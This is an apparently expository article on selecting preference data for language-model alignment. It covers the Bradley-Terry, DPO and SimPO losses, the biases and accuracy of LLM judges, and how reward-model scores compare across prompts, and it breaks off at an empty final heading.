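# Selecting preference data for language model alignment: LLM judges, reward models and reference answers as signals

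## What is preference data, and when can it be selected?

Preference data records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it late in a large language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and reply like an assistant. Nobody has a formula for tact, clarity or a well-judged refusal, so developers cannot train for those qualities directly, but they can show the model pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) attributes much of that method's success to how much easier it is to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

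Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so it matters which pairs get them. Selection means deciding which pairs to label or train on, and an automatic score can guide the decision. The score may come from an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two) or a reward model (a model trained on preference labels or ratings to give each response a number). It may also be a reference-based score, which measures how closely a response matches an answer taken as good. Selection is useful only if a model trained on the selected pairs performs better than one trained on the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

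### From a prompt to a preference pair

A prompt in Lambert's book asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. A model writes two poems, and only one follows this rule. Before anyone has judged which poem is better, the prompt and both responses join a candidate pool, from which developers pick pairs to label or train on.

Developers can fill the pool with responses from the model they are training, known as on-policy responses, or with responses from other models. Lambert favours on-policy data because each model has its own patterns of writing, and labels on text from a closely related model work better in training, though he concedes that there is little documented evidence for this. Song (2026) adds, in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build such data, that generating fresh responses takes a lot of computing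 and that low-quality ones can make training unstable.

Next a labeller compares the poems. In the interface that Anthropic used in 2022, a person talked with the model, saw two possible replies and marked a preference on an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint for a tie. The usual methods discard most of this detail before training and keep only the winner and the loser. The resulting preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. "Chosen" only means better than the alternative. Both poems may be bad, but a model can still learn from the comparison.

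Some datasets start from ratings instead. The labeller rates each response to a prompt separately, and the dataset's builders then pair the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

A short program could settle the goldfish case without a labeller by checking first letters, and it could check a sum against a known answer. Selection matters most for prompts where the label takes judgement. Song describes a broad move from people to LLM judges for these labels, for reasons of cost and consistency. Lambert reports that labels written by models perform about as well as human ones in academic experiments, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how much of each kind they use.

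### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on a pair, a developer needs a rule that connects scores to the chance of winning. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that is decades older than language models. Under this model every response has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that response A beats response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

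$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, two points give 88% and three give 95%. The reward margin is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and many selection methods start from it.

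A reward model learns its scores from labelled pairs by minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose that the reward model puts the rule-keeping poem two points ahead. If the label agrees, the loss is about 0.13. If the label points the other way, the loss is about 2.13, some seventeen times as much. A wrong label on a pair that looks clear therefore pulls hard on the model, which is one reason why developers worry about unreliable labels.

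Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing in either formula. Training compares responses only within a prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not by itself make score levels comparable across prompts. A reward model may well learn a sensible common scale anyway, but selection rules that rank prompts by their average score need some care.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

In the older way of using preference pairs, developers first train a reward model on the pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

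Both routes start from the same goal, a high reward without much drift from a reference model, usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. Lambert works through the derivation. The best possible model for that goal, $\pi^*$, has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the reference model, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how heavily drift counts against the reward, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

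$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, so it drops out as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ leaves one term $\hat r$ for each response, and the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two:

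$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_c - \hat r_r)\big], \qquad \hat r_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The subscript $i$ is either $c$ (chosen) or $r$ (rejected), $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, a score based on how much more probable the model in training makes a response than the reference model does. If training has doubled the probability of the rule-keeping poem and halved that of the other, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.14. The probability that the chosen poem wins is then only 53%, so widening the margin would still lower the loss.

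The size of the DPO update varies from pair to pair because it contains the factor $\sigma(\hat r_r - \hat r_c)$, where $\hat r_r$ and $\hat r_c$ are the implicit rewards of the rejected and the chosen response. The factor is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly by a wide margin and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. At the first step, the model is identical to the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets a factor of one half. DPO can't distinguish a near-tie from an obvious win at that point because the dataset doesn't record how strong each preference is, but an external score can supply this information.

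SimPO, a variant from 2024, drops the reference model and works with the average log-probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right) \right]$$

The lengths $|y_c|$ and $|y_r|$ count the tokens in each response. Dividing by them matters because the log-probability of a response is a sum of negative numbers, one per token, so a long response nearly always has a lower total than a short one. In this loss, $\beta$ only scales the averages, and $\gamma$ is the target margin between the scaled averages of the chosen and rejected responses. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained an 8-billion-parameter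 Llama model with $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1. With these values, the chosen response's average log-probability must be more than 0.5 higher than the rejected response's for the expression inside the sigmoid to be positive.

Leaving out the reference model saves memory. It also makes SimPO weight pairs unequally from the first step, according to the probability the starting model assigns to each response. A selection rule that helps under one of these losses may therefore help less under the other, so results for the two are best read separately.

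### When a developer can select

A developer could drop the goldfish prompt at three moments, and the savings differ.

Developers can start selecting preference data before any responses exist, when they have only prompts. Dropping a prompt at this stage avoids having to generate, score and label its responses. However, LLM judges, reward models and reference-based scores all need a response to grade, so a developer has to choose prompts by their topic, apparent difficulty or resemblance to prompts that proved useful before. Lambert treats writing prompts as a major use of human effort in its own right, and sometimes as a separate problem from comparing responses.

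Once the two poems exist but have no label, all the scores are available. The developer scores the whole pool and buys labels only for the pairs that look worthwhile. Every pair must still be generated and scored, so selection saves money only if a score costs much less than a label. It usually does when people label the pairs, but it may not when an LLM judge does, because scoring every pair with a comparable judge takes about as much computation as labelling them all. Lambert describes a typical contract for human labelling as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, which would give a developer several chances to rescore the pool and choose the next batch.

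Discarding preference pairs after they have been labelled does not recover the money spent on labelling, but it shortens training and can produce a better model if the discarded pairs were harmful. Removing or relabelling pairs because their labels are thought to be unreliable is called cleaning.

Song's survey sorts current methods differently, by whether they select data after the pool is built or while it is being built, and by whether they rely on margins or on the model's uncertainty. These categories are based on how the dataset is built rather than how labels are bought, so they do not show whether a method saves any labelling.

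Claims about annotation costs need checking, because it is convenient to imitate selection before labelling by filtering a dataset that already has labels. Lee and colleagues present their method as a way to cut annotation costs. In their experiments, they scored the responses in existing datasets, picked about a third of the prompts and trained on those. Instead of buying labels for these prompts, they used the ones already in the datasets "for convenience".

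This is a reasonable simulation as long as the selection score does not use the labels. The reference-based version meets that condition because it scores responses by their similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. The LLM-judge version does not, because its scores are the GPT-4 ratings that came with the dataset. The dataset's preference labels come from the same ratings, so the selection could not have come before the labelling. When a model wrote the labels, the result carries over to human labelling only if people would label the selected pairs about as reliably as the model did.

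### The datasets and tests that recur

UltraFeedback is the dataset behind that example and is often used to test selection methods. It contains about 64,000 instructions, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 graded every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lambert credits the dataset with starting the wave of work on DPO. Its responses come from a fixed set of older models, so experiments on it generally provide little evidence about selection from on-policy responses.

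People labeled several of the other datasets. Anthropic-HH (for "helpful and harmless") comes from the company's 2022 work with the eight-point scale and contains conversations that end in a chosen and a rejected reply. HelpSteer2, from the chip maker NVIDIA, contains human ratings of each response on attributes such as helpfulness and correctness; a companion set adds direct preferences between responses. PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, covers safety and has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. Preference-Dissection is much smaller, with 5,240 prompts from a public site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt has two responses, a human preference, and the preferences of 32 language models, so the dataset is useful for checking automatic scores against human judgments.

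Two of the usual tests of whether training improved a model use another model as the evaluator. In MT-Bench, the evaluator grades the trained model's replies in two-turn conversations. In AlpacaEval, it chooses between the trained model's response to a single instruction and a fixed opponent's response. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the trained model wins. Both scores depend on the evaluator, and the win rate also depends on the opponent. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluator for MT-Bench. For AlpacaEval, they used GPT-4o mini as the evaluator and a version of GPT-4 as the opponent. Figures from papers that made other choices are not comparable with theirs.

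RewardBench tests reward models rather than chatbots. It measures how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better response in a pair. The better response is already known, so no model has to act as evaluator.

Using a model as an evaluator becomes a problem when that model also influenced the data selection. In Lee and colleagues' reference-based experiments, the same version of GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and graded MT-Bench. Training data selected for its similarity to GPT-4o's answers could raise scores partly by making the trained model write like GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that automatic evaluators may be biased and that human evaluation would help, but they did not do any.

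## How does an LLM judge score a pair?

To score a pair with an LLM judge, a developer gives it instructions, a prompt and one or two responses, then reads a grade or verdict from its reply. Small choices in this procedure determine whether a selection rule gets a usable margin between the responses or many ties.

### The judge's prompt and its reply

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses a common type of judge prompt. The instructions tell the model to "act as an impartial judge" and list what to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The user's prompt and the response follow, each between labelled markers. Some judge prompts also include a reference answer.

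An LLM judge can evaluate a pair in several ways, depending on the prompt. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one response and gives it a whole-number score, here from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it receives both responses and scores each in the same reply. In pairwise ranking, it only names the better response, although some versions allow a tie or add a "significantly better" option.

A program then has to find the judgment in the reply, so the instructions fix a format, such as "Rating A:" followed by a number. Some small models often break this format. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran 2,400 comparisons in both orders and got usable replies to 2,396 of them from Qwen3-8B, but to only 1,831 from Llama-3.1-8B. When Wang and colleagues found no valid grade, they recorded the lowest one. That is harmless in a benchmark with few failures, but in selection,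 a lowest grade recorded because of a formatting error can give a pair the widest margin in the pool. A developer who selects by margin would do better to drop these pairs.

### Grades and verdicts

Suppose a judge grades the two goldfish poems 8 and 5, for a margin of 3 and an average of 6.5. Another pair with grades of 4 and 1 has the same margin but an average of 2.5, so a selection rule can use the average to tell a good pair from a poor one. A bare verdict, which only ranks the two responses, would be identical for both pairs and would give no margin or quality level.

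Grading each response separately also takes fewer calls to the judge when a prompt has many responses. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so separate grading takes four calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve. Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three results.

Grade levels depend heavily on the judge, though. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' work on scientific requests, 61.1% of scores from the strictest of three judges fell below the line for acceptable work, compared with 38.8% from the most lenient. A rule that keeps prompts with an average grade of at least 7 could therefore select quite different data if the judge changed. Margins should be affected less, because strictness that lowers both grades in a pair equally leaves the difference between them unchanged.

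The more accurate format depends on the size of the judge. Wang and colleagues tested judges on RewardBench, giving half a point for a tie. GPT-4o reached 90.5% with comparisons and 88.0% with separate grades. Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with separate grades and 74.2% with its best comparison setting. Wang and colleagues recommend comparisons for large judges and separate grades for small ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the advice for large judges needs retesting on newer models.

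### Ties and the judgment distribution

Coarse scales hide differences between responses. If a judge gives both poems in a pair a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, the margin and variance of their scores are both zero, so any rule that uses either measure will treat the pair as a tie.

But a language model computes a probability for every possible grade before it prints one. These could be the probabilities behind the two 4s:

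| | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 5% | 60% | 35% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Poem B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

The mean grade weights each grade $k$ by its probability:

$$\bar{s}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k \; p(k \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $K$ the top of the scale. The printed grades give a margin of 0, while the means give 0.6 in favour of poem A. A developer needs the judge's token probabilities to compute the means. Without them, the developer can approximate the means by sampling several grades and averaging them, which takes more compute.

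Wang and colleagues compared a judge's most likely grade, which is the one it prints, with the mean of its probability distribution over grades. When judges graded each response separately from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B's on 35%. On those tied pairs, the mean picked the right response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Over the whole benchmark, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The mean beat the most likely grade in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, format and test set.

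A finer scale does not eliminate ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades still tied on 20% of pairs, partly because the judge favours round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave a typical multiple of five about eighteen times the probability of the numbers next to it.

Asking the judge to explain itself before grading (chain-of-thought prompting) can make the mean less useful. The explanation commits the judge to one view, so its probabilities bunch around one grade. When Llama graded responses separately, explaining first cut its accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found the opposite for Claude Sonnet 4, whose agreement with human labels rose from 58.0% to 65.2% when it reasoned step by step. The results are compatible because Soumik's judges compared responses and the experiment recorded only the final verdict, not the probabilities. Wang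 and colleagues also found that small judges need the explanation when they compare responses. A developer who wants margins from the probabilities should probably ask for the grade first.

All of this concerns accuracy on benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on data selected with the finer scores.

### Position bias and order swapping

An LLM judge that compares two responses may change its verdict when their order is swapped. Shaik and colleagues tested four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 32–50% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on which one response is objectively correct. On MT-Bench, whose model replies are also used to test judges, it changed 17–38%. Repeating the original order on 100 pairs changed no verdicts, so random variation does not explain the flips. JudgeBench verdicts that stayed the same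 after the swap were right 60–69% of the time, while the first verdicts on the remaining pairs were right 47–51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

Large judges favour one position less on average, with exceptions. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far the first response's share of wins was from 0.5 for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. A judge with a gap near zero can still change many verdicts when the responses swap positions, if it favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others.

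The bias also varies with the material, so judges need testing on a sample of the actual candidate pool. Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in 794 of the 908 comparisons that the paper counts as biased.

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. When the two verdicts conflict, the simplest rule is to record a tie. In Soumik's tests, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2% on 400 MT-Bench pairs. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response has some superficial appeal, it cut GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. Some of that drop comes from the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a better response and Soumik gave no credit for ties, so every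 conflict counted as an error.

Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders before choosing a winner keeps more information. Suppose the judge gives poem A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The verdicts conflict, but the average is 65%. If the developer treats this as a win probability in the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward margin of $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. A comparison can therefore supply a margin, though not a quality level, and the margin is only as good as the judge's probabilities. In one test by Wang and colleagues that allowed ties, averaging first raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

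Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the second run by predicting flips from the judge's internal activations just before its verdict. On JudgeBench, their predictor gave a flipping pair a higher risk than a stable one 85% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 62% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B. They did not measure how many runs this would save, and the method requires access to the judge's internals.

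When a judge grades each response separately, the order of the responses can't affect the scores, but the order within the instructions still can. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that grade with a rubric, a list of criteria. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, balancing the order within the rubric changed the top-ranked response for 21–38% of prompts.

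### Length and formatting

Two measurements from 2026 seem to disagree about whether LLM judges still prefer long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length between two responses and the verdict, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. Soumik padded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the padded version minus the share on which it preferred the original. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

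Both studies used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge, so a difference in judges can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways besides length, and those differences can mask a weak preference for padding. Padded pairs keep the content fixed. They are the more relevant test when one model in the candidate pool writes much longer answers than another, though 50 synthetic pairs is a small sample.

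In their comparison prompts, Wang and colleagues tell the judge to ignore length. Soumik tried order swapping, a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning and combinations of these, but none reduced length bias across all the judges.

Formatting had a larger effect. When Soumik's judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who checked 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73–97% of those pairs. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the two large biases to +0.60 and +0.49. Soumik recommends making the formatting uniform before judging. This seems sensible for selecting preference data too, since a wide margin may otherwise reflect mostly formatting.

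### Preference for the judge's own writing

Many judges overrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with other judges' ratings on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts. The bias ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrate their own answers.

A judge's preference for its own answers could be partly deserved, since a strong model's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting a trusted judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. The bias was present even when the names of the answers' authors were hidden, and showing the names reduced it by about 8%.

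Judges may prefer their own outputs because of style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list, so the sets didn't reflect anyone's writing style. When authorship was hidden, the judges did not prefer their own selections. Labels saying who had made each selection brought back a bias, even when the labels were false. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier work that is consistent with this explanation, which found that judges favour text they would consider probable. That would also explain why judges tend to favour models from their own family, a pattern in several of the studies that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews.

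This bias matters most when the pool mixes responses from several models, because responses from models related to the judge may win by inflated margins. If one model wrote both responses, much of the bias should cancel out of the margin, but it can still inflate the quality level.

### Accuracy against human labels

Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges in March and April 2026. These are the shares of labels that six of the judges matched, leaving out pairs that people had called a tie:

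| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% |

A stronger judge evidently helps much more with identifying correct answers than with predicting which replies experts prefer. The best new models are far ahead on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct, while an 8-billion-parameter model comes within four points of the leader on MT-Bench, where the labels record expert preferences.

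Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges because some of it is luck. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$, and the agreement expected by chance is $p_e$. No judge had a kappa above 0.51 on MT-Bench. Correcting for chance probably does not fully explain so low a figure, because 85% agreement with two equally common answers would give a kappa of 0.70. The human ties that the percentages leave out are likely to have lowered kappa too.

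Agreement is lower on a broader range of preference data. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 21 judges on 50,013 pairs from 17 public sources, most of them labelled with human or AI preferences. On average, the judges matched the labels 66.5% of the time. Two recent models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1, did similarly in a small check in *Towards Spec Learning* (2026). Both matched the labels on 75% of 40 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH and 65% of 40 pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

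Much of this disagreement comes from how judges weigh a response's attributes. Cao and colleagues also asked the judges about 87 attributes, such as clarity and specificity. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time (leaving out two judges with severe position bias). Fitting new attribute weights to each dataset's labels raised average agreement to 72.0%. On the three datasets where the researchers varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A developer with a small budget for human labels could therefore spend some of it on adjusting the judge before scoring the pool.

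Adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier judges shared so many mistakes on RewardBench that they were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.8. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges largely lost their accuracy advantage over the open-weight ones.

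## How does a reward model score a pair?

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single score, so there is no written verdict to parse. But a reward model must be trained on preference labels or ratings before it can score anything, so some of the labelling cost is upfront.

### Training and scoring

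During training, the model scores both responses of a labelled pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so pairs that the model ranks against the label get the most weight in the update, as in DPO. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the chosen response is three points ahead, and about 0.95 when it is three points behind.

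Four responses to one prompt make six overlapping pairs, and Lambert describes how reward models overfit when developers shuffle such pairs into the dataset separately. OpenAI's InstructGPT team instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from one prompt. For Llama 2, Meta accounted for the strength of each preference by subtracting a margin from $\Delta$, so that a strongly preferred response had to outscore the other response by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement had shrunk with scale.

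A trained reward model scores a response in one pass, without generating text. For 10,000 prompts with four responses each, this takes 40,000 passes, and subtracting the stored scores gives the margins for all 60,000 pairs. The model scores each response separately, so position bias can't arise. Its scores are not whole numbers, so exact ties are rare.

A developer who downloads an open reward model benefits from labels that someone else paid for. If no open model covers a subject well, the developer has to buy labels first, and any claimed saving should account for their cost. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper source of labels in logs of people talking to chatbots. They used a language model to classify each user message by the feedback it gave on the previous response. In a sample of 10,000 messages, 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive.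 The full logs still yielded about 186,000 usable examples without anyone labelling a pair.

### Score levels across prompts

The Bradley-Terry loss ignores a constant added to both scores in a pair, and that constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Take a trained reward model $r$ and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$, where $f(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in every margin, so $r'$ has exactly the same loss as $r$, however many labels the dataset contains. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent. They are not equivalent for a developer who ranks prompts by mean reward, as this example shows:

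| Prompt | Scores | Mean | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish poem | 3 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Birthday toast | 0 and −2 | −1 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Birthday toast, with 4 added | 4 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 |

A rule that keeps the prompt with the higher mean score would pick the poem in the first case and the toast in the second, although both sets of scores fit the labels equally well. Shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount changes the quality measure but not the margins or variability, so anyone who selects prompts by quality needs another reason to trust the score levels.

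Reward scores may be partly comparable across prompts because the same network scores them all. It can't set the level for each prompt independently, and features that mark a bad response to one prompt probably lower the score on others. But Rafailov and colleagues mention earlier work that normalised rewards to average zero for each prompt, so prompts could no longer be ranked by their average reward.

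There is little evidence on real reward models. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and compared each score with the response's rank among the hundred. The relationship varied by prompt, so the same score could belong to a top response for one prompt and a middling one for another. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model answers some prompts better than others.

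Peng and colleagues tested score levels more directly by checking whether a score could predict if a user would react well or badly to a response. Their model did significantly better than reward models trained on pairs. It predicts the user's reaction on a scale from 1 to 4, so its scores can be compared across prompts. It also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of feedback that the test used.

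Labellers could fix the levels by comparing responses to different prompts, because $f(x)$ then no longer cancels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory allows such comparisons. It also shows that, if scores follow a bell curve for each prompt, these comparisons have larger reward differences on average and so produce more consistent labels. It is unclear, though, whether people can sensibly compare responses to unrelated prompts, such as a poem and an answer about tax. For reward models that score one response at a time, a survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), recommends treating scores mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration. A developer could check calibration by having people rate responses to a sample of prompts and comparing the ratings with the mean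 rewards.

### ArmoRM and absolute ratings

ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, learns partly from ratings of single responses. Its developers, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), wanted to keep information that is lost when a dataset records only the winner of each pair. They point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair rated 5 and 1 then becomes the same training example as a pair rated 3 and 2.

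They started with a Llama-3 reward model already trained on pairs, froze it, and added a layer that predicts 19 ratings for each response, such as helpfulness, correctness, safety and verbosity. The ratings come from eight datasets with different scales, so they rescaled them all to run from 0 to 1. They trained the layer to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings. Adding a constant $c$ to correct predictions now raises the squared error by $c^2$, so this stage does determine the level of each rating.

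A second small network, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each rating counts. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $r_i$ is a predicted rating and $g_i(x)$ its weight for this prompt. The weights are never negative and add up to one. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple $\lambda_i$ of the verbosity rating $r_{\text{verb}}$, chosen to make the correlation zero on UltraFeedback.

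The gate brings back part of the problem of comparing scores across prompts, because it weights the objectives differently for each prompt. Suppose it puts all the weight on safety for a risky prompt, and two harmless responses score 0.95 each. For a maths prompt it puts the weight on correctness, and two decent solutions score 0.6 each. The first pair has the higher mean, but the two means measure different things. The gate learned its weights from about a million preference pairs with the pairwise loss, which does not make total scores comparable across prompts. ArmoRM's mean score is therefore a more credible measure of quality than a purely pairwise model's, but it still needs checking.

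ArmoRM's training data includes UltraFeedback, Anthropic-HH and part of PKU-SafeRLHF. When researchers use ArmoRM to select pairs from one of these datasets, it may already have trained on those pairs' labels, so the experiment is a poor test of how well it selects from an unlabelled pool.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the pairwise model it was built on and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The gain over the pairwise model can't all be credited to absolute ratings, because the million pairs used to train the gate included 80,000 from a mathematical reasoning dataset, and reasoning was one of the two categories that improved most.

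ArmoRM's margins are also tiny. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models, found average margins of 0.02–0.10 for ArmoRM and 4–10 for a reward model from the developer Skywork. A rule such as "keep pairs with a margin above 1" would discard nearly everything under one model and little under the other. Ranking pairs and keeping a fixed share avoids the problem. Alternatively, a developer can convert margins into probabilities by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on a few labelled pairs:

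$$P(\text{the higher-scored response is better}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta + b)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the higher score minus the lower one. Peng and colleagues used this method, known as Platt scaling, and found that their model was more accurate on pairs with wider margins.

### The implicit reward

DPO produces a reward model as a by-product. The implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$ of any response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for $y$ to the starting model's. Computing it takes one pass through each model. Like other reward models, the implicit reward depends on earlier labels, here the ones used for DPO training.

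The implicit reward leaves out the prompt-dependent term $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the DPO derivation, so its levels have no firm meaning either. If the responses come from the starting model, the average implicit reward even has a known value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is never negative. A low average means that training changed the model's behaviour on that prompt a lot. The responses may still be good, so this average is unsuitable as a quality score.

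### Dr. SoW

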